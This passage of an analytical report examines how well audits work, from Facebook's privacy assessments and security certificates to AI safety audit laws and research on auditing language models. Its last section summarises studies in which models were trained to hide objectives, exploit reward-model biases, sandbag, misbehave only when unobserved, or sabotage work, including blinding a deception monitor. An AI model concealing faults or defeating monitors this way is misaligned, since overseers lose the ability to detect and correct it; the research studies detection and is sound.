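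The auditors did run tests, so the process was not entirely circular. But in auditing, a "test" can be as simple as asking an employee whether a procedure exists. Gray cites a security writer's example of a company that bans weak passwords. One examiner might only read the policy and confirm that it bans them, while another might try to open an account with a weak password and discover that the software accepts it.

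PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy throughout the two years to 11 February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook learned that the developer of a quiz app had sold millions of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

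The app had collected the data in 2014, before the two years began, and Facebook had since changed its rules to stop other apps from doing the same. PwC could have been right that the newer controls worked. But a company that learns its users' data has been sold also needs a way to trace the data and warn the users. MIT Technology Review reported that it was not known whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale. If it had not, the audit failed because it depended on management for information. If PwC knew, the more likely explanation is that Facebook's criteria did not require PwC to count the sale in its verdict.

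In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of failing to maintain a programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks, including those from outside app developers. PwC had concluded nearly the opposite. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle, so no court decided who was right, but PwC's opinion counts as an error if audits are judged by whether the regulator took enforcement action.

PwC had already found a related weakness in 2013. Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data, and PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether two of them, Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry, followed its policies. The public learned of this in 2018 from a letter to a senator, as Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports. The FTC had released a version of the assessment a few months before with this finding blacked out, according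 to ETCentric's *Facebook Fails to Police Device Makers’ Use of Personal Data*. The assessment's details were more informative than its verdict, as was true of hospital accreditation and going-concern warnings.

The scope also had gaps. When the FTC asked in 2015 how the assessment had treated companies Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client". PwC explained that the assessment excluded affiliates operating independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017. Its letters show that someone at the agency was reading the reports, but that the reports did not make clear what they covered.

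The published version of Google's first assessment has a similar omission. The FTC later alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking during the period the assessment covered. Gray found no mention of this, though it could have been in a redacted passage. Two famous cases can't show how often privacy auditors miss violations, but in both, readers of the published report would have had no warning.

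### A new assessor with more power

The settlement with Facebook changed the assessor's job. The new order, which took effect in April 2020, required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently rather than rely primarily on management's statements. Facebook could no longer replace the assessor on its own, because the FTC had to approve any appointment or removal. The order also specified the contents of the privacy programme in much more detail and extended the programme to services such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

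The new assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm that Facebook selected and the government approved. In July 2021, Protiviti reported that the programme's main elements were in place, but that "gaps and weaknesses" remained and Facebook needed to do substantial further work.

The new rules may well explain part of this harsher verdict, but the assessor, the privacy programme and the standard Facebook had to meet had all changed at once. Protiviti was also examining a programme that was only six months old. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) says in the company's defence that the assessment covered the first six months of a 20-year agreement. (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021.) To separate the effects of these changes, the FTC would have needed PwC and Protiviti to examine the same programme under the same criteria.

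In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied heavily on Protiviti's findings to argue for stricter terms. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have made the assessor's verdict matter a great deal, but also given Meta a much stronger motive to seek a lenient assessor. Meta challenged the FTC's power to reopen the order, and they were still litigating the issue in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

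Protiviti's report was a large part of the FTC's evidence, so the FTC's action is not independent proof that Protiviti was right. Some of the FTC's other allegations are more useful for this purpose. For example, the FTC said that coding errors had let children using Messenger Kids chat with people their parents had not approved. An auditor could have tested that directly by setting up accounts and trying to start such a chat.

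Outsiders learned little from Protiviti's work. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, says the FTC blacked out the 230-page report's explanation of the gaps, how Protiviti tested outside apps, and how many documents it reviewed. Meta said the redactions protected confidential commercial information. The FTC could act on the full report, but users deciding whether to trust Facebook had only the general conclusion.

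A settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 requires more disclosure. According to Protiviti (2026), which has a commercial interest in such work, an independent auditor must evaluate measures such as age checks and parental controls and publish summaries of its findings. Readers will learn more from these summaries if the auditor describes the faults instead of only counting them.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

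Security certificates should be easier to test than privacy assessments, because many breaches become public. But there is little evidence, and much of it comes from organisations that sell or promote the certificates.

SOC 2 is the report that American business customers most often request from software suppliers. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over other matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months. The supplier describes its own system and controls, much as Facebook did. Gray thinks the Facebook and Google assessments were probably a kind of SOC 2 report.

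Suppliers normally show these reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. Researchers can find out which companies suffered a breach, but not which had a clean report or what it covered, so even the basic table of verdicts and outcomes is very hard to build.

PCI DSS is a security standard that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment. The retailer Target said it had been certified in September 2013. Thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the company that November and December.

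Defenders of PCI DSS often cite Verizon, which both investigates breaches and sells assessments against the standard. In 2015, Verizon reported that in ten years of investigations it had never found a company that was fully compliant at the time of its breach. That finding doesn't show how many of the companies held a certificate, which is all a customer could have known.

It is also weaker evidence about compliance than it seems. Verizon later found that only about 28% of organisations were keeping up full compliance in 2019. If 72% of companies are non-compliant at any time, and so are 100% of companies that suffer breaches, then:

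likelihood ratio of non-compliance ≈ 100% ÷ 72% ≈ 1.4

The two figures come from different years and different groups of companies, so the comparison is rough. Even 1.4 may be too high, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in will look harder for a broken rule than an assessor on a routine visit. The 72% still counts against the certificate, because if most companies slip out of compliance between assessments, a certificate issued in spring is weak evidence of a company's security in autumn.

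Regulators have disagreed about how much weight to give a clean security assessment. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, one commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Gray disagrees and wants the FTC to state plainly that obtaining an assessment is not a safe harbour. Ohlhausen's rule would be fair to companies that acted in good faith, but it would also give careless companies more reason to hire a lenient assessor.

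The most impressive figure comes from the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. The government, which promotes the scheme, says that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an applicant answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests.

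Insurance claims are a good outcome to study because they cost money and do not depend on the certifier's opinion. Taken at face value, the figure means that a certificate cuts the risk of a claim to about a twelfth, whereas a clean opinion from an American financial auditor only halves the odds of bankruptcy. It would be surprising if a reviewed questionnaire were that much more informative than a financial audit.

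Selection probably explains a good part of the gap. Suppose the five protections themselves halve the number of claims. For the total reduction to be 92%, the organisations that apply would have to be 84% less likely to claim than others even without the protections (0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08). Some of that difference could be real, since an organisation that applies is more likely to have someone in charge of its computers. As with workplace safety certificates, selection doesn't matter to an insurer setting prices, but it would matter to a government thinking of making the scheme compulsory.

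Some of the gap may also come from how firms got their insurance. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get a small insurance policy free with the certificate. A firm that bought cyber insurance is likely to remember it after an attack, while one that received a policy with its certificate may forget it or claim on a larger policy elsewhere. A convincing study would follow certified and uncertified firms of the same size and industry that had bought the same cover, and compare their claims before and after certification.

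### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar certificates quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating evidence for its clients and of writing conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without a real examination (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

If this is true, the reports carried no information, because clients would have received the same verdict whether they had strong controls or none.

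Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, denied the allegations, and Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Analytics Drift reported that no regulator or professional body had taken formal action by 4 April. Y Combinator's decision doesn't establish whether the reports were sound.

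Development Corporate relates the accusation that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical passages, including the same grammatical mistakes. Shared wording alone is weak evidence, because auditors use templates for the parts of a report that rarely change. Identical descriptions of individual clients' tests and results would be far more damaging. Even then, an outsider would need to check the controls directly. For instance, an independent tester could pick 30 of the clients at random and see whether former employees can still log in.

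Whatever happened at Delve, customers had reason to be suspicious before the leak. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that reports of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. A customer who sees such a record should ask what would have made a supplier fail.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is one of the few laws that require audits of AI systems. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

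The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

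For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8.

Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders can't tell whether more than 90% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision.

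A missing audit can therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 employers use no automated tool, 100 use a fair one and 100 use a biased one. If all the employers with fair tools publish an audit and all those with biased tools decide that the law doesn't apply to them, applicants will see 100 reassuring audits. Of the 900 employers that publish nothing, 11% use a biased tool, compared with 10% of all employers, so an applicant learns almost nothing from a missing audit.

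A mandate is supposed to add findings about reluctant firms, but employers that can exempt themselves keep those findings out. An employer can even commission an audit, look at the result and then reconsider whether the law applies. This would explain why so few published ratios are low, though most tools may simply have had ratios above 0.8.

The city could have reduced the problem by checking employers' decisions about whether the law covers them, but it did little of this. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies that the city's consumer agency had also looked at and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*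 (2026).

The second look shows that the agency's own reviews missed most of what another reader could find, but it does not establish whether the hiring tools were biased. According to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants depend on the agency most in those cases. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A simple change to the law would also help. If every large employer had to declare whether it uses a screening tool and, if so, why it considers the tool exempt, it would be clearer why an audit was missing.

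### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes this kind of escape harder. The European Commission, the EU's executive, names the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal duty, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall verdict negative.

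That last rule makes the overall verdict a poor way to compare platforms or audit firms. Suppose a careful platform fails 2% of its duties on average and a careless one fails 10%, with 50 duties and each failure independent of the others. Even if auditors make no mistakes, 64% of careful platforms and 99% of careless ones will receive a negative overall verdict, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Without any extra work by the auditors, readers could instead flag platforms with three or more negative conclusions. This would flag 8% of careful platforms and 89% of careless ones, raising the ratio to about 11.

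The Commission's enforcement decisions could be used to test the auditors, but only duty by duty. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches. It said that X's paid blue ticks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The test would compare these findings with what auditors had concluded about the same three duties, both at X and at platforms that the Commission has not penalised. A negative audit verdict on X for an unrelated fault would not count as a success.

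Timing complicates this test. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audits. An auditor who later marked X down on the same points may only have been repeating what the Commission had already published. The evidence that auditors had found problems themselves would be much stronger if they had reached negative conclusions on duties the Commission had not yet questioned, and the Commission had then found a breach of those duties.

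## What will auditors of AI developers be asked to judge?

Under a new Illinois law, auditors will judge each of the largest AI developers mainly against its own safety framework, a published account of how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. PwC's examination of Facebook's privacy programme similarly used criteria specific to the company. In this section, an unsound developer is one whose models later contribute to a catastrophe of the kind the framework is meant to prevent.

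### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The Daily Herald reports that legislators clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

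The audits apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Act covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Auditors therefore have no reason to check whether a chatbot gives individual users dangerous medical advice.

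From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about such a model, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model counts as that dangerous.

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The verdict does not directly cover the duties to report safety incidents to the state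 within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the Act's text.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. The Act doesn't specify whether auditors may run their own tests on a model, so some may rely on the developer's test records.

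The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the verdict. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

### What the law leaves open

No state body accredits the auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the developer judges first whether they have it. They must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, but the Act names none for AI safety. It doesn't define substantial compliance either, so one auditor might excuse a late safety test that another would treat as a failure.

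Section 10 sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security.

State officials may never see the full report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy, though the developer must keep one while it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, because they exempted any the state holds from public-records requests. The attorney general could presumably demand the report in a lawsuit, but the evidence needed to justify suing might be in the redacted pages.

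A developer that skips the audit, breaches its own framework or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For any company the audits cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### A strict promise broken and a lax one kept

Alder and Beech are two invented developers. Alder's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model and major update for its ability to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and that Alder will wait for their report before each release. In May, Alder releases one update two days before the report arrives. The report finds no new danger.

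In its framework, Beech promises only that its own staff will test each model once, before its first release. Beech will hold back a model only if the model can guide an amateur through every step without other help. Beech runs the test, the model falls just short of that threshold, and Beech releases it. Over the year, Beech also releases three major updates untested, as its framework allows.

If Alder's auditor considers the early release a material failure to comply, Alder gets a flag and Beech gets a clean verdict. Anyone using the verdicts to pick the safer developer would then choose Beech, even though its protection against the danger is much weaker. If the auditor instead decides that a two-day lapse still leaves Alder in substantial compliance, both developers pass and the verdicts don't distinguish them.

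The same thing can happen across a whole industry, because a strict framework contains more promises to break. Suppose that strict frameworks contain 100 promises that an auditor can check and lax ones contain 10. Every developer breaks each promise with a probability of 1%, and auditors flag anyone who breaks at least one. They will then flag 63% of the strict developers and 10% of the lax ones. If there are equal numbers of each, and 5% of the strict developers and 20% of the lax ones are unsound, auditors flag about 20% of unsound developers and 39% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is:

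20% ÷ 39% ≈ 0.5

A flag would therefore be mildly good news about a developer.

A developer can also avoid a flag by weakening its framework. Illinois lets a developer make a material change and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Alder could have dropped its promise to wait for the biologists, released the update the same day and explained the change the following month. The auditor might then have found no breach, though an attentive reader could have noticed the change.

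### What a compliance verdict can still reveal

These audits can still catch a developer that misdescribes what it does. Suppose Beech's website falsely claims that outside experts test every update. Section 10 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who compares the website with Beech's test records should flag the claim, however lax Beech's framework is.

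The verdict is also more useful to someone who reads the frameworks. Without an audit, a reader would have little reason to prefer Alder's framework to Beech's, because Alder's promises might be empty. If an auditor confirms that Alder kept all but one of its promises, and explains the exception, the reader has good grounds for ranking Alder first. Among developers with equally strict frameworks, a flag should normally be a bad sign, because the flagged developer didn't do what the others did. But readers need enough published detail to compare the frameworks and judge how serious each breach was.

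The law can also stop developers from writing very lax frameworks, but the Illinois list of ten topics does this only in part. If Beech's framework didn't say how Beech protects its models from theft, the auditor could find a breach of section 10. But Beech's weak test for pathogens would pass, because the Act requires a threshold without saying how strict it must be.

### Laws and bills elsewhere

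California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but neither requires an audit. If a developer breaks its promises, the state has to learn of it from the developer's own reports, a whistleblower or an investigation.

A bill before the New York State Senate (2026), S10373, would add yearly audits to the RAISE Act. The auditor would list each time a developer had not complied with its framework, and check whether the developer's statements to the public and the government matched the audit's findings. The auditor would also say where the framework was too unclear to assess. This would help when a framework promises to test models "where appropriate", since almost nothing the developer did could count as a breach.

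The New York bill would fill two of the gaps in the Illinois law. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited auditors, and officials could inspect the unredacted report. The auditor, not the developer, would publish the summary. But the auditor would still mainly judge whether the developer had followed its own framework, so Beech could pass and Alder could fail.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, provides for two kinds of audit. One is a yearly check on whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. It would apply to developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

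The other audit would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. A federally licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. This verifier could reject Beech's threshold even if Beech had followed its framework fully. A Commerce Department official would also set minimum requirements for all frameworks, which could include tests after every major update.

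A verdict of adequacy would depend on a model's benefits as well as its danger, however, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that two models each carry an expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion a year, and that one brings $5 billion of benefits and the other $1 billion. Only the first would pass, although they are equally dangerous. People who would bear the harm without sharing much of the benefit would learn less from this verdict than from a separate estimate of the risk.

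The verifiers would also have a reason to flag too much. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The bill contains no equivalent penalty for false alarms. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so they could prefer ones with a record of leniency.

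The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat if a different verifier did the work, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier.

*FRONTIER* grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have licensed the verifiers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that audits would have taken place twice a year and that verifiers would have been protected from lawsuits. The July bill kept a broad form of that immunity, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

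As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from enforcing their own audit requirements for AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November. Under the revised version, Illinois could keep its audits if they counted as more protective, but it is unclear who would decide. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

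The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, puts more emphasis on the model itself. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. An evaluator might well discover that Beech's model is dangerous. But the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the evaluator, unlike an auditor, need not reach a verdict on the developer.

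| Law or proposal | What an outsider judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| New York S10373 | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and consistency of its statements | Introduced in May 2026, not law by late July |
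| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | House bill, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | House bill, under revision |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers' audits and assessments | Draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks of the model | Voluntary code, published in 2025 |
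| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

### The White House accord

The first audits may be voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that describes four layers of oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements.

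On 3 December, the six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on the last day and then receive no findings for years.

The auditors' task may be harder than checking compliance with a framework. A control may run exactly as the company planned and still fail to stop a model from breaking into another company's computers, and an auditor could discover this by testing it. However, the accord doesn't specify a testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might attack the controls for months while another's interviews a few managers, and both could report that the controls work.

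The description of the auditor's task has also changed. The September accord calls for an auditor to assess controls. The December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), says the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing the model continuously, or it could just be a loose description of the original task.

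The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for the controls, and have until 31 January 2027, a month after they are due to hire their auditors, to adopt them. An auditor who starts work before then may have no agreed criteria for judging whether a control is good enough. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. The four layers don't include publication, so outsiders may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor concluded.

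## Can auditors tell a sound AI model from an unsound one?

An auditor hired "to monitor model safety" may have to judge the model itself as well as the company's paperwork. Researchers can measure this skill with planted-fault tests, in which they train a hidden fault into a model before giving it to auditors. In this section, an unsound model has a hidden fault, whether planted or natural, and a sound model is a comparable one without it.

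### A chatbot with a secret aim

The best-known of these tests appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores its answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a chatbot on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One of the 52 was that reward models give terrible scores to any answer in which the chatbot admits that flawed training might have affected it.

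*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four teams of people had to find the single aim behind dozens of an AI model's habits, such as putting chocolate in odd recipes. The teams were not told the aim in advance, and three of the four found it.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most important aids to winning were tools for examining the model's internal workings and a search engine for its training data.

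An auditor may not have the training data, or no particular part of it may be to blame for the model's aim. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In the same game, played on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors with this tool and no training data found the aim 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals.

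### Fifty-six faulty models

One chatbot is too few to show how well auditors do in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 faulty versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Each had one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses about the fault and succeeded if any was right.

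| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many opening phrases that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to complete | 58.0% |

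For the last three tools, a second AI model wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Extra tools could also do harm. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. The adjustments for honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agents followed false leads.

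Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known faults to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. An agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts on the same 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best one, so the improvement may be only one percentage point.

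These percentages show how often the agent's ten guesses included a correct one, not the sensitivity of a verdict on whether a model is sound. All 56 models had a fault, so the experiment couldn't produce a false alarm, and an agent that must make ten guesses will accuse even a sound model of something. A list of ten guesses is useful to a developer who can follow them up, but it doesn't tell a customer whether the model has a fault at all.

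The self-descriptions produce false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues looked for one kind of fault, 33% of the answers from models with that fault included an admission of something similar, compared with 15.8% of the answers from models with other faults. A single admission therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

### Sound models in the line-up

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including sound models and three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work. One saboteur, told in a test to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, stopped the crashes by making the program detect nothing.

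An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model, so all five judgements were right.

The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. The saboteurs were also harder to identify because the harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models that the public uses. If the saboteurs had been compared with a better-behaved model, the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three.

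Five models are too few to give reliable error rates. Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to escape detection. Treutlein and colleagues intended the test as a basic check, which any useful audit should pass.

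Auditors do worse when the fault is harder to see. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of auditors could not reliably tell models that hid their abilities from harmless ones.

### What deeper access reveals

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.2 3B a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The preference showed when someone asked about favourite animals or drinks, but otherwise the models wrote much like the original. Two kinds of auditing agent looked for the preference in 30 separate sessions each. One found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

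The researchers then used the original model as well. A model with a hidden preference gives its possible next words slightly different probabilities than the original does, on every prompt, even an unrelated one. The researchers trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate these differences. Because the add-on was too small to copy all of them, it mainly learned the strongest and most consistent one, and the preference began to appear in ordinary answers. The same agent now found the owls in 70% of sessions and the Fanta in all of them. The other agent's success rate rose from 13% to 30% for the owls and from 17% to 67% for the Fanta. A full-sized copy was much less useful because it also learned the other changes that had masked the preference.

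An auditor who can only chat with a model can't do any of this, because it requires the original model and the suspect model's exact probabilities.

In the newest experiment, from November 2026, ordinary testing gave no information about which models were faulty. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five faulty versions of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and five matching sound versions. One faulty model, for example, left out obvious dangers when it gave advice, but only if it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the faults and collected 100 answers from each model each time. The faulty and sound models showed the faults at indistinguishable rates, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.

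Kane and colleagues next trained all ten models on blatant examples of the faults, letting only a small share of each model's parameters change. Each faulty model picked up its own fault faster than its sound twin did, much as someone who spoke French as a child will usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. For most faults, the method worked best when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned quickly.

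An auditor can use the method to confirm a suspected fault but not to discover an unsuspected one, because the auditor needs examples of the fault to train on. Kane and colleagues also say they have not established how often the method misses faults or raises false alarms. The ten provocations were a weak comparison in one respect, because an auditor who happened to tell the models that nobody would review their answers would probably have seen the faults without any training.

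In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals, which require access to its parameters, helped on some models, but the best prompting tools did better overall. Some of those prompting tools need more access than a customer's chat window gives, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's answer. Auditors in Illinois, who may not be allowed to run their own tests, could have less access than the auditors in any of these experiments.

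### Planted and natural faults

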